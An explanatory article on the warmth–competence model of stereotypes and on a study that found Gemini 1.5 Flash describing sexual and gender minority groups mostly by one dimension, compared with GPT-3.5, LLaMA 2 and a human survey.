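# Language models that describe a social group as warm or as competent, but not both

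## What does it mean to describe a group by warmth or competence alone?

People judge social groups mainly on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, sincere and trustworthy a group seems, and competence is how able, skilled and assertive it seems. Social psychologists have found both dimensions in opinions about nationalities, age groups, women and men, and political candidates. Computer scientists have recently used them to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These models pick up stereotypes from the human writing they are trained on.

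Most descriptions of a group touch on both warmth and competence. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found an exception in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that tended to give each group traits from only one of the two dimensions.

### Four combinations of warmth and competence

People who meet a stranger need to know whether that person means them well or ill, and whether the person can act on those intentions. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) traces the two dimensions to these questions. Kindness and honesty (warmth) bear on a person's intentions, while skill and intelligence (competence) bear on whether the person can carry them out. Other psychologists use labels such as communion and agency for what Cuddy and her co-authors regard as nearly the same pair.

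The stereotype content model applies the idea to groups. For *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues asked 73 students and 38 other adults, all from Massachusetts, to score 23 groups from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) on traits such as "intelligent", "confident", "warm" and "sincere". To reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, the researchers asked how American society views each group, not what the respondents themselves thought. All the traits in the final scales were positive, so respondents marked a group as low in competence by giving it low scores on positive traits rather than by choosing insults.

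The groups' scores varied on both dimensions, and many groups scored high on one and low on the other. These mixed scores were new, because earlier theories had treated prejudice as general dislike and could not easily explain why people saw the elderly as sweet but useless, or the rich as capable but cold. Fiske and her co-authors also proposed that people see high-status groups as competent, and groups that seem to compete with the rest of society as cold. On this account, rich people are seen as capable but cold because they have status and seem to compete.

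Each of the four combinations tends to evoke a different emotion: admiration, pity, envy or contempt. In *The BIAS Map* (short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) added behaviour, using two surveys with 616 people in total and two experiments with 350. On their account, warmth governs active behaviour, so people help groups they see as warm and harass groups they see as cold. Competence governs passive behaviour, so people associate with groups they see as competent and neglect those they see as incompetent. Together, the two rules give the following map.

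| Warmth | Competence | Example group | Emotion | Behaviour towards the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Middle-class people | Admiration | Help and association |
| High | Low | Elderly people | Pity | Help, but also neglect |
| Low | High | Rich people | Envy | Association, but also attack |
| Low | Low | Homeless people | Contempt | Attack and neglect |

People's treatment of the groups in the two middle rows is unstable. In their 2008 review, Cuddy and colleagues describe older and disabled people who get too much help at some times and none at others, and minority shopkeepers whose stores people use in ordinary times and loot when order breaks down.

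The BIAS map's central claim is that stereotypes lead to behaviour by way of emotions, and the evidence for this is uneven. A Norwegian replication with 244 people, *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, found the general pattern, but each kind of behaviour was linked to stereotypes through one emotion, where the original theory predicted two. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* (Findor, Lášticová and colleagues, 2020), an experiment with 1,269 ethnic Slovaks, found that scores also depended on whether respondents were asked for their own view or for the view of most people in Slovakia. This distinction also applies to language models. The prompts that Ostrow and Lopez used told the model to report society's view, so its answers are reports of a stereotype rather than opinions.

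### Valence, direction and representativeness

A description of a group can be flattering or unflattering, can place the group high or low on warmth or competence, and can focus on one of these dimensions more than the other. These three properties are easy to confuse, and most work on bias in language models has looked at only one or two of them. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) name each property in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*.

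Direction is where a trait falls on its dimension. "Friendly" is high in warmth and "insincere" is low in warmth. Valence is how positive or negative a description is overall, whatever it is about. Direction and valence usually agree. "Clever", for example, is both high in competence and a compliment. But "aggressive" is high in assertiveness, which is part of competence, and few people would take it as praise. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (2022), Nicolas, Bai and Fiske studied words that 400 people had written about social groups, and found that direction and valence correlated above 0.73 for sociability, morality and ability, but only at 0.41 for assertiveness.

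Looking only at valence (how positive a description is overall) can also hide a problem, because a positive description may present a group as warm but not competent. In what psychologists call the "women are wonderful" effect, people rate women in general very positively. Cuddy and colleagues explain that these high ratings are based on warmth, and that the same people do not see women as particularly competent.

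The representativeness of a dimension, such as warmth or competence, is the share of a group's listed traits that concern that dimension, whether high or low. If someone calls a group "smart", "educated" and "unassertive", all three traits concern competence, although "unassertive" is low and the others are high. If the traits are "smart", "assertive" and "warm", the group is high on both warmth and competence, but two of the three traits concern competence.

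Nurses and doctors show how much direction and representativeness can differ. In one study, Nicolas and colleagues showed each of 402 online participants six groups from a pool of 87. Participants wrote down three characteristics that came to mind for each group, and later rated the same groups on scales from 1 to 5. They rated nurses and doctors almost the same, as very warm and very competent. In their own words, however, they wrote mostly about the warmth of nurses and mostly about the competence of doctors. They seldom mentioned competence when describing nurses, even though they rated nurses as highly competent.

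The sample for any single group is modest, since 402 people describing six groups each gives about 28 people and 80 words per group. Part of the result is also arithmetic, because a person who uses two of three answers for warmth has only one left for everything else. Still, the shares provided information that the scales lacked. A group's competence score predicted its overall evaluation with a coefficient of 0.18 when none of a participant's three words concerned competence, and 0.32 when all three did. For warmth the rise was smaller, from 0.34 to 0.43. How competent people think a group is seems to matter more to their overall evaluation when the group brings competence to mind.

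Nicolas and Caliskan found the same separation in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. They asked it for 50 characteristics of each group, using many labels for the 87 categories. Direction accounted for about 5% of the variation in share for warmth and about 6% for competence. Engineers and musicians, for example, came out equally high in competence, but more of the traits for engineers were about competence. When the researchers replaced group labels with surnames common among Asian, Hispanic and White Americans, direction accounted for 37% of the variation for warmth and 27% for competence, so the two properties were still distinct, but less so.

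### Skew, tilt and the mixed stereotype

A mixed stereotype rates a group high on one dimension and low on the other. The standard example, "kind but incapable," judges the group on both dimensions, favorably on warmth and unfavorably on competence. Such stereotypes are common. Cuddy and her co-authors cite a study of national and ethnic stereotypes in Central and Eastern Europe in which 37 of 58 groups fell into one of the two mixed combinations.

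A reader who sees a group described as "kind, gentle, caring" learns that its members mean well but nothing about what they can do. This description is skewed, meaning that almost all of its warmth and competence traits come from one dimension. Skew concerns representativeness, not whether the description is favorable. "Greedy, dishonest, hostile" is just as skewed towards warmth, because all three words describe a lack of it.

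A skewed description could fit more than one cell of the table above. A group described as kind, gentle and caring could belong with the admired middle class or the pitied elderly, and the BIAS map predicts association with the former and neglect of the latter. A group described as "clever, efficient, decisive" could attract admiration or envy, and the map predicts help for an admired group and attacks on an envied one. Whether readers leave the missing dimension open or assume it is low is a question for psychological research on omitted traits.

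A list can also lack both dimensions, which is a separate case because neither has displaced the other. Nicolas and colleagues found that people who are poor or obese got some of the lowest scores on warmth and competence, yet the free descriptions of them contained comparatively many words about appearance, health and emotion.

Tilt is milder and far more common than skew: both dimensions appear, but one appears more often. Nurses and doctors are examples. Nicolas and Caliskan report another for Asian surnames in ChatGPT, where 21% of the characteristics concerned warmth and 34% concerned competence. Tilt and skew differ in degree, but the distinction matters because tilts are easy to find and are weak evidence that a model drops a dimension altogether.

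A list of three warm words from one respondent is very weak evidence of skew, since a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row one time in four. Detecting skew requires looking at many answers together.

### Rating, selection and elicitation

The type of question determines whether skew can show at all. Ostrow and Lopez gave three tasks to two kinds of respondents, people and models. In the rating task, respondents score a group from 1 to 5 on each given trait. In the selection task, they pick the one trait from a list that best fits the group. In the elicitation task, they supply traits for the group in their own words, without a list.

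Ratings cannot reveal a missing dimension, because the researcher supplies the dimensions. If the question is how competent nurses are, every answer is a judgement about competence, even a rating of 1. The models in the study were asked to rate groups on eleven warmth traits and eleven competence traits, so a full set of ratings includes a number for each trait, whether or not it would have come up unprompted. Ratings can be lopsided, but a group with 4.5 for warmth and 2 for competence has a mixed stereotype, and the ratings show both parts of it. A free description might not show the same low opinion of the group's competence, because withholding praise looks the same as not raising the subject.

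A selection task can leave out a dimension, but a single answer is uninformative because one pick must leave out either warmth or competence. Repeating the task makes it informative. Ostrow and Lopez ran each selection prompt ten times per group, and if every pick is a warmth trait, the model never picked competence as the best fit. However, because the model has to pick the best fit, it may pick a warmth trait every time even if it associates the group only slightly more with warmth than with competence.

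Elicitation, by contrast, lets respondents choose what to describe as well as which words to use, so they can mention both dimensions, one or neither. Ostrow and Lopez asked the models for five keywords at a time, which leaves room for both "caring" and "skilled". If ten such lists, or fifty words, include nothing about competence, the wording of the question is not the cause. The drawback is that someone has to decide which words count as warmth or competence. Ostrow and Lopez's method classified "brave" and "resilient" as competence words, but they note that such words also allude to the discrimination that a group has faced.

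## Which study found the skew, and what did it show?

The finding about Gemini comes from *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh in which Ostrow (2024) tested three language models for stereotypes about gender and sexuality. Ostrow and thesis adviser Adam Lopez published a shorter version in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Both versions cover the same experiments, but only the thesis reports the average scores and describes the refusals in full.

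The researchers wanted to know whether language models reproduce stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities, because most earlier work on gender bias had considered only women and men. They were not looking for skew, and the evidence for it is a pattern in one of the three models they tested. Neither version of the paper reports a statistical test of that pattern.

### Groups, traits and models

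The seven groups were women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. In small trials, similar labels such as "straight" and "heterosexual" produced similar answers, so Ostrow kept the most common labels.

Each dimension had eleven traits, which Ostrow and Lopez combined from earlier studies:

- **Warmth:** friendly, good-natured, kind, nice, nurturing, sincere, tolerant, trustworthy, understanding, warm, well-intentioned.
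- **Competence:** able, assertive, capable, competent, competitive, confident, decisive, efficient, independent, intelligent, skillful.

All of these traits are positive, as were those Fiske and colleagues had used. In pilot tests, the models generally refused to rate social groups on negative traits.

In the summer of 2024, Ostrow tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 2 7B Chat, a smaller model that anyone can download. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, was 0.9 for GPT and Gemini, whose survey answers hardly changed at other values. It was 0.6 for LLaMA, because at higher temperatures the model went off topic or switched to other languages.

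In the main rating prompt, Ostrow named one trait and one group and asked the model for a score from 1 to 5 "as viewed by society", with reasons in three keywords. Ostrow ran this prompt ten times for every trait and group, for up to 220 ratings per group from each model. In the selection prompt, the model had to choose one trait from all 22. In the elicitation prompt, it had to give five keywords. Ostrow ran that prompt ten times per group, for up to fifty keywords.

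GPT answered all of these survey prompts. Gemini and LLaMA often declined, usually with an apology or a warning about the harm of stereotypes. Google's safety filter also blocked about a third of the prompts to Gemini, so Ostrow and Lopez switched it off after checking that it made little difference to the answers that got through.

Even without the filter, Gemini refused the main rating prompt so often that Ostrow ran two alternative rating prompts twenty times per group. One of the alternatives listed in the thesis has the model choose a trait and then rate it, so Gemini's ratings and selections come partly from the same kind of question. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements.

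Gemini and LLaMA refused least often for men and most often for heterosexual people, the two groups that people rated most competent. They refused second least often for bisexual people, whom survey participants described in some of the most negative terms, so refusals did not simply follow prejudice.

### The human survey

For comparison, Ostrow and Lopez surveyed 97 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants. Everyone did all three tasks for all seven groups, again reporting society's view, not their own. The sample was young, with 79% aged 16 to 35. Women made up 54%, men 43% and nonbinary people 2%. The researchers screened for fluent English but not for country, so the "society" in the question could differ between participants.

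People rated heterosexuals high on both warmth and competence, and nonbinary people low on both. They rated women as warm but not very competent, and men as competent but not very warm. Gay men, lesbians and bisexual people fell in between. At least one group was therefore near each of the four combinations in the stereotype content model.

People and models chose from different word lists in the selection task. The list for people had ten compliments and their ten opposites, such as "cold" for "warm". Participants picked both warmth words and low-competence words most often for women. Negative words overall were most common for nonbinary people, followed by bisexual people. For gay men, participants picked slightly more competence words than warmth words, even though the same participants had rated gay men slightly higher on warmth than on competence.

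In the elicitation task, the most frequent words for women included "caring" and "nurturing" but also "weak", while those for men included "leader", "confident" and "aggressive". "Confused" was the most frequent word for both nonbinary and bisexual people. For heterosexual people, words about warmth and words about competence were almost equally common, and "normal" and "natural" also appeared. All four minority groups received fewer words about warmth or competence than the other three groups.

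People's free descriptions leaned clearly toward warmth for women and competence for men, so a model that does the same for these two groups is repeating a familiar stereotype. Only the results for the other five groups can show whether Gemini did something unusual.

### Ratings: warmth up, competence down

Ostrow gives the following average ratings, with warmth first and competence second in each cell.

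| Group | People | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.55 / 2.62 | 4.01 / 3.23 | 3.65 / 3.26 | 3.86 / 2.85 |
| Men | 2.13 / 3.95 | 2.94 / 3.90 | 2.89 / 3.55 | 2.82 / 3.92 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.24 / 3.72 | 3.31 / 3.76 | 3.23 / 3.55 | 2.96 / 3.50 |
| Gay men | 3.10 / 2.98 | 3.42 / 3.10 | 3.59 / 3.14 | 3.30 / 3.05 |
| Lesbians | 2.64 / 3.13 | 3.46 / 3.19 | 3.25 / 3.19 | 3.21 / 3.16 |
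| Bisexual people | 2.88 / 2.82 | 3.27 / 2.98 | 3.18 / 3.04 | 3.51 / 2.96 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 / 2.27 | 3.04 / 2.84 | 3.18 / 3.05 | 3.51 / 2.92 |

In Gemini's column, groups that score higher on warmth almost always score lower on competence. Correlation measures this relationship on a scale from −1, where one score falls at a constant rate as the other rises, to 1, where both rise at a constant rate. Across the seven groups, the correlation between the average warmth and competence scores in the table is −0.91 for Gemini, −0.35 for LLaMA, −0.32 for people and −0.20 for GPT.

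Women and men are at opposite ends for every respondent, which lowers all of these correlations. Without them, the correlation is 0.73 for people, 0.40 for GPT, close to zero for LLaMA, and −0.97 for Gemini. Among the remaining groups, people gave the better-regarded ones higher scores on both dimensions, while Gemini gave groups with higher scores on one dimension lower scores on the other. Five groups are too few for the exact values to mean much, but the difference in sign between people and Gemini is clear.

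Two groups account for much of the difference. Human raters gave nonbinary people the second-lowest warmth score, while Gemini gave them the joint second-highest. Heterosexual people received the second-highest warmth score from human raters and the second-lowest from Gemini. Gemini therefore had no group that was clearly high or clearly low on both dimensions. (An appendix to the thesis lists Gemini's warmth score for heterosexual people as 0.28 above the human score, but the averages show that it was 0.28 below.)

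Gemini's ratings varied little across repeated runs. For each group and dimension, the average standard deviation was between 0.14 and 0.46 points on the five-point scale. Ostrow and Lopez also re-analysed the ratings using only the trait words that had held up best in a later validation study, and the overall patterns changed little. Neither check tests the effect of the prompt's wording, and a different prompt might produce a different pattern just as consistently.

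The trade-off in the ratings resembles a set of mild mixed stereotypes rather than skew. Gemini's lowest average for any group was 2.82, close to the middle of the scale, so it rated no group as entirely lacking warmth or competence. Lesbians got almost the same score on both, 3.21 for warmth and 3.16 for competence. The case for skew depends on the other two tasks.

### Selection: one kind of compliment per group

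LLaMA refused the selection prompts so often that Ostrow and Lopez left it out, leaving Gemini and GPT. Gemini picked words mostly from one dimension for each group, choosing warmth words for women, gay men, bisexual people and nonbinary people, and competence words for men, heterosexual people and lesbians. People had rated those last three groups the most competent, so the dimension Gemini favoured was often plausible, but the strength of its preference was unusual.

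Ostrow reports that both GPT and Gemini picked far more warmth words than competence words for gay men, and both followed the usual stereotypes of women and men. The models differed on the other four groups. GPT picked warmth and competence words about equally for heterosexual, bisexual and nonbinary people and slightly favored warmth for lesbians, while Gemini strongly favored either warmth or competence for each group.

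Gemini rated lesbians slightly higher on warmth than on competence, yet picked far more competence words for them. A firm choice of words may therefore reveal little about the underlying association. A difference as slight as the one in the ratings could reverse with different wording.

The models' picks are also hard to interpret because their list contained only compliments. A participant who thought that society looks down on a group's abilities could choose "incompetent". A model could indicate this only by choosing a warmth word, which could also mean that the group is seen as especially kind. Gemini's run of warmth words for nonbinary people could mean either. The human and model percentages are hard to compare too, because people's picks fell into four categories and the models' picks into two that had to add up to 100%.

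The number of runs also matters. In ten runs of the basic selection prompt, a model with no preference would still put eight or more of its picks on the same side about 11% of the time. With seven groups, this would more likely than not happen for at least one. A strong lean for every group would be much harder to attribute to chance, and the published bar charts show roughly this for Gemini. But without counts or a significance test, a reader cannot tell how easily chance could have produced each group's result.

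People and models also produce a mix of warmth and competence words in different ways. If half of the 97 participants pick a warmth word for a group and half pick a competence word, the total is balanced even though each person chose only one. Gemini is a single respondent answering ten times, so differences between individuals can't even out its answers. GPT is the fairer comparison because it answered under the same conditions, and its results were still more mixed for several groups.

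### Elicitation: the preferred dimension changes

The elicitation task is the best place to look for skew, and Gemini seldom refused the task's prompt. Ostrow and Lopez write that Gemini's keywords for a group often had high rates of warmth or competence, "but rarely both". GPT's keywords followed the human pattern closely, and LLaMA's followed it more loosely.

For three of the seven groups, however, the dimension that Gemini favoured was not the one it had favoured in the selection task.

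| Group | Mostly selected | Mostly elicited | Same dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Warmth | Warmth | Yes |
| Men | Competence | Competence | Yes |
| Gay men | Warmth | Warmth | Yes |
| Lesbians | Competence | Competence | Yes |
| Nonbinary people | Warmth | Competence | No |
| Bisexual people | Warmth | Competence | No |
| Heterosexual people | Competence | Warmth | No |

Choosing at random between two dimensions would produce a match for about three or four of the seven groups. Gemini matched for four, including women and men, for whom people and all three models lean the same way. Gemini's answers were least stable where they had been most unusual. The three reversals were for nonbinary, bisexual and heterosexual people, who are three of the four groups for which Gemini's selections had stood out from GPT's.

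Here, "skew" means only that, within a single task, most of Gemini's answers about a group came from one dimension, which could depend on the question. Gemini mostly described bisexual people as warm when asked for the best-fitting trait, but said more about their competence when asked for keywords. The data do not support the broader idea that Gemini described each group in a fixed, one-sided way, with nonbinary people as kind and heterosexual people as capable.

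The keywords make the reversals look less dramatic. Gemini's most frequent keywords for nonbinary people were "fluid", "creative", "brave", "open-minded" and "diverse". For heterosexual people they were "traditional", "normal", "stable", "family-oriented" and "romantic". Few of these words are plainly about kindness or skill, and the study used a dictionary and a measure of word similarity to determine which ones counted as warmth or competence. All three models also gave more warmth words than competence words for heterosexual people, so this half of the reversal is not unique to Gemini.

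In every model, nonbinary and bisexual people were also among the groups with the fewest warmth or competence words of any kind. For women and men, about three quarters or more of the keywords related to warmth or competence. A lopsided share for a nonbinary person is therefore based on fewer words than the same share for a woman. The words were not independent either, because the same few adjectives recurred across the lists.

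### Stories

Few people ask a chatbot to list stereotypes, so Ostrow and Lopez also tested creative writing, a more ordinary use. They used five prompts, three of them modelled on a 2023 study of stereotypes by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, and ran each prompt five times per group. One prompt, for example, asks for a story about a lesbian character, and another tells the model to imagine being a bisexual person and describe itself. A program then picked out the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the researchers counted how many related to warmth or competence.

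Warmth and competence words made up at most a quarter of the total, because most of a story is about things like eyes, hair and villages. Warmth words outnumbered competence words for most groups. The story results matched the human survey less closely than the keyword results had, but groups that people rated as more competent generally drew more competence words in the stories too.

In the story task, Gemini no longer stood out in the same way. Ostrow found it more consistent there than in the survey tasks, and neither version of the study describes a one-dimensional pattern in the stories. In one of them, Gemini's bisexual heroine, Elara, is the best carpenter in her village and loves the elder's daughter. The elders condemn her and she leaves. Elara has both skill and affection, and a few hundred words give a model far more room to show both dimensions than one pick from a list. A single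 story is only an illustration, but the lack of any reported skew in this task suggests that the effect may be limited to short survey answers.

To find stereotypes, the researchers looked for words that were much more likely to appear in stories about one group than in stories about others. In Gemini's stories, these included "grace", "kindness" and "love" for women, and "knowledge", "shoulders" and "physical" for men. Across all three models, stories about nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians often dwelt on hardship and rejection. Counting warmth and competence words misses this almost entirely, since a character can be both kind and capable in a story that is mostly about suffering.

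For this task, the paper and the thesis differ on which of the distinctive words from Gemini and LLaMA belong to gay characters and which to bisexual ones. Both also attribute a line about lifelong "discrimination and marginalization" to a lesbian character, but the full text in the thesis is about a bisexual woman.

### Looking beneath LLaMA's answers

A model's text is the product of many choices between possible next words, each with its own probability. Because LLaMA runs on a researcher's own computer, Ostrow could read these probabilities directly. The test used five sentence templates, such as "[Group] are more [trait] than others", and recorded how probable each of the 22 traits was in the gap. For each group, the result was the warmth share of the total:

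warmth share = (sum of warmth probabilities) ÷ (sum of warmth probabilities + sum of competence probabilities)

Ostrow averaged this share over the templates. A share of 0.5 would mean that the two sets of words were equally likely.

Warmth words were much more likely than competence words for every group. Competence words were more likely for men and heterosexual people than for other groups, as the other results would suggest. In LLaMA's written answers, by contrast, men scored higher for competence (3.55) than for warmth (2.89). Ostrow calls the results inconclusive and leaves the discrepancy for further research.

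Word frequency could be part of the reason. "Nice", "kind" and "warm" are everyday words that fit after almost any subject, while "decisive" and "skillful" are rarer, and the formula does not correct for this. If so, comparing the shares between groups would be safer than interpreting each share on its own, and the test agrees better with LLaMA's ratings on that comparison.

A more basic limit for studying skew is that the test covers only LLaMA. Nobody outside Google could read Gemini's probabilities in the same way, so the study cannot show whether Gemini leaned heavily towards one dimension or leaned only slightly, but enough to decide nearly every answer.

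### The models are gone, or nearly so

Researchers can no longer check Gemini 1.5 Flash directly through its public interface. Google released a second version in September 2024, after the tests, and shut the model down on September 29, 2025, some weeks before the paper appeared. OpenAI's list of models due for retirement, *Deprecations*, gave October 23, 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in November OpenAI was already directing users of much newer models to the GPT-6 generation. LLaMA 2 can still run on any suitable computer, but it is the only model without usable selection data.

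Ostrow took two of the prompts from *StereoMap*, a 2023 study by Jeoung, Ge and Diesner that also tested GPT-3.5. The two studies' results differ for men, whose warmth and competence scores were closer together in *StereoMap*. Ostrow notes that the prompts were not identical and that OpenAI kept updating the model, so the difference does not refute either result. But this comparison involves GPT, the steadiest of the three models, and the thesis has no similar comparison for Gemini.

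Later research on the same groups has not always measured warmth and competence. *QueerGen* (2026), for example, examines how models complete sentences about queer and non-queer people, but scores the completions for sentiment, regard, toxicity and variety. A model could do well on all four and still describe a group only as kind. A proper replication would need to score warmth and competence separately, use several wordings of each question, and include many more than ten runs.

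## How do people describe groups on the same two dimensions?

Gemini's answers look odd only when compared with people's, and Ostrow and Lopez surveyed 97 people, a small sample for that comparison. Psychologists have much more evidence. In their surveys, people lean towards either warmth or competence for most groups. A short description from one person often leaves out the other dimension, sometimes on purpose.

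### Ratings: most groups lean one way

The survey of 73 students and 38 other adults from Massachusetts was only the first part of the work behind the stereotype content model. Fiske and colleagues then surveyed 148 more students about a new list of groups. This time volunteers had named the groups, so nobody could object that the researchers had picked them to suit the theory. Finally, five samples from Colorado, Massachusetts, Wisconsin, Florida and Illinois, with average ages from 20 to 78, rated six groups each. (The paper gives a total of 230 people for these five samples, but the numbers it lists add up to 294.)

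For every group, the researchers tested whether the gap between its competence score and its warmth score was larger than chance would explain.

| Respondents | Groups | Groups with a clear gap | Groups with a clear gap and a mixed stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 students | 23 | 20 | 13 |
| 38 other adults | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 148 students | 24 | 19 | 9 |
| Five varied samples | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The last column counts a group as having a mixed stereotype only if there was a clear gap between its two scores and it fell into a cluster with one high and one lower score. This excludes groups such as welfare recipients, whom respondents scored low on both dimensions but slightly lower on competence. By this stricter count, about half of the groups in the first survey and over a third in the second had mixed stereotypes. The bottom row deserves less weight because the researchers chose those six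 groups from the edges of their earlier results.

Some of the gaps between warmth and competence were wide. On a five-point scale, the 73 students rated rich people 1.74 points higher on competence than on warmth, and housewives 1.48 points higher on warmth than on competence. But the lower rating in a mixed stereotype was often near the middle of the scale. The cluster that contained rich people, feminists and businesswomen averaged 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth, which is just above the midpoint.

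The survey of 148 students included three of the groups that Ostrow and Lopez later used. Men scored 1.09 points higher on competence than on warmth, while women and gay men scored higher on warmth, by 0.44 and 0.35 points. The differences were in the same directions in Ostrow and Lopez's own survey.

A group's average rating near the middle can also combine two opposite stereotypes. In preliminary studies, students rated Black people in the middle on both warmth and competence. When Fiske and her co-authors asked about Black professionals and poor Black people separately, similar respondents rated the professionals as more competent than warm and the poor as more warm than competent. The researchers suspected that gay men's middling scores might also combine several contrasting stereotypes, but they did not test this.

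Respondents largely agreed about how society sees each group. Fiske and her co-authors compared the answers of white women, white men and members of ethnic minorities in 280 statistical tests, and only 8% showed a difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

### Free descriptions: warmth, competence and much else

People who rate a group have to give an opinion on both dimensions. To learn what people mention on their own, Nicolas and colleagues developed the spontaneous stereotype content model, which sorts the words people write about a group into more than a dozen kinds of content. The model splits warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness.

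In the researchers' first study, 400 American online workers each listed six characteristics for each of six groups, from a pool of 43 that included vegans, chief executives and elderly people. In the second, 250 people each wrote one word per group, as fast as they could, for 30 of 87 groups. The researchers classified the answers using dictionaries, which are lists of words for each kind of content. The most common kinds were as follows.

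| Content | Six words per group | One quick word per group |
|---|---|---|
| Morality (warmth) | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| Sociability (warmth) | 16.2% | 11.6% |
| Ability (competence) | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| Assertiveness (competence) | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| Emotion | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| Status | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Appearance | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Health | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Political and religious beliefs | 4.2% | 7.0% |

The four rows for warmth and competence add up to about 65% in the first study and 58% in the second. Both totals are somewhat too high, because one word can count under several headings. The study in which people described nurses and doctors avoids this double counting, because its 402 participants assigned each of their own words to a single category. They classed about 31% as competence and 23% as warmth, or 54% in total. But the participants had no categories for appearance, health or emotion,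 so they may have put some words about these into the categories they were given.

The rest of the content also helps predict how favourably people think society views each group. Nicolas and his co-authors found that ratings of warmth, competence, beliefs and status explained 47.5% of the variation in this measure, and that adding the full content of the written words raised the figure to 54.5%.

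Whether people mention warmth or competence more often depends partly on how many words the researcher asks for. Warmth was more common when people wrote six words, and competence was more common when they wrote one. The two studies used different sets of groups, which may account for some of the change, but the order of words within the longer lists also suggests that length matters. Words about ability tended to appear early in the list, while words about sociability became more common towards the end. A request for a few keywords may therefore produce a larger share of competence words than a request for a long list, even from the same person.

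Short lists are also often one-sided by chance. Suppose that each word has a 23% chance of concerning warmth and a 31% chance of concerning competence, regardless of the group and the other words. Nearly 60% of three-word lists would then mention only one of the two dimensions. This would fall to just under 40% for five words, the number that Ostrow and Lopez requested, and to practically zero for fifty. Actual lists are probably more one-sided than this, because someone who has written "kind" may well go on to write "caring".

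### Do the rating scales measure two separate things?

Average scores for warmth and competence are meaningful only if the traits on each scale belong together. Fiske and her co-authors checked this with factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together. They ran it separately for each group and kept the traits that went together for most groups.

Their first competence scale still had a flaw. It included "competitive" and "independent", and groups that scored high on competence also tended to score high on a separate measure of competition with the rest of society (correlations of 0.33 among students and 0.55 among the other adults). In the second survey, the researchers dropped both traits and the correlation disappeared. They also dropped "tolerant" from the warmth scale. The lists that Ostrow and Lopez gave to language models include all three words.

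In 2022, Friehs and colleagues re-analysed published data from many studies that used such scales. They found that a model with two separate factors, warmth and competence, often fitted people's answers poorly. The scales also often worked differently for different groups. If "confident" suggests competence in one group and arrogance in another, the same average score can mean different things for the two groups.

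Poor fit can result from one badly chosen trait or from a scale that combines two related qualities, so it does not show that warmth and competence are illusions. Nicolas and his co-authors found evidence of such combinations in free descriptions, where words about ability were mostly favourable, words about morality were mostly unfavourable, and words about sociability were close to neutral. A scale that averages "friendly" with "honest" would not distinguish a group seen as friendly but dishonest from one seen as honest but unfriendly.

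Other psychologists doubt that these are the right two dimensions. According to Nicolas and his co-authors, supporters of the rival ABC model asked people to arrange groups by similarity and found that status and political or religious beliefs best explained the arrangement. Caldera and Mosso (2026) cite a review that partly reconciles the two views by proposing that two broad dimensions can be enough when people judge many groups at once, but that people judge a single group in more detail.

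For one-sided description, the dispute matters most when the evidence is ratings. Small differences between groups' average warmth ratings are less trustworthy than they look, whether people or models gave the ratings. Counts of freely chosen words do not depend on the internal consistency of the rating scales.

### The compensation effect

Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, found that when people compared two groups, the group that seemed more competent seemed less warm. This is the opposite of what the halo effect predicts, which is that people tend to think someone who is good in one respect is good in others.

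Participants read about what members of two groups had done. One group's behaviour showed high competence and the other's showed low competence, while the evidence about warmth was ambiguous for both. Participants rated the competent group as colder. When the researchers varied warmth instead and left competence ambiguous, participants rated the warm group as less competent. The larger the difference participants saw between the groups on one dimension, the larger the opposite difference they saw on the other.

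Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt reported in *You want to appear competent?* that negative information about a group on one dimension could even improve people's impressions of it on the other. In a 2010 review of this research, *Compensation between warmth and competence*, Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd concluded that this trade-off is specific to warmth and competence.

Compensation affects people's choice of words too. In an experiment in *The innuendo effect* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske, 2012), participants chose captions for pictures of behaviour by members of a competent group and an incompetent group. They chose more abstract captions for cold behaviour when the group was competent, and for warm behaviour when the group was incompetent. An abstract caption, such as "is unfriendly" instead of "walks past someone", makes an act sound like a lasting trait.

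Compensation produces mixed stereotypes rather than skew, because people still judge both dimensions. It also depends on comparison. Gemini rated warmer groups as less competent, which looks like strong compensation, but each of the main rating prompts named only one group, so the model had no second group to compare it with. The human participants in the same study rated all seven groups and could compare them. But apart from women and men, they rated warmer groups as more competent, which is closer to a halo effect. A trade-off that appears with two invented groups need not appear across a range of real ones.

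### The innuendo effect

A description that covers only warmth leaves readers to infer competence. To test how they do this, Kervyn and his co-authors asked 139 students to imagine belonging to a group of three that needed a fourth member, either for a trip or for a class assignment. Two members had met a candidate called Pat and gave a one-sentence verdict. The students then estimated, on scales from 1 to 7, how warm and how competent those two members thought Pat was.

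| The speakers' verdict on Pat | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Nice, sociable and outgoing | 5.59 | 4.18 |
| A very positive overall impression | 4.98 | 5.02 |
| Smart, hard-working and competent | 3.84 | 5.78 |

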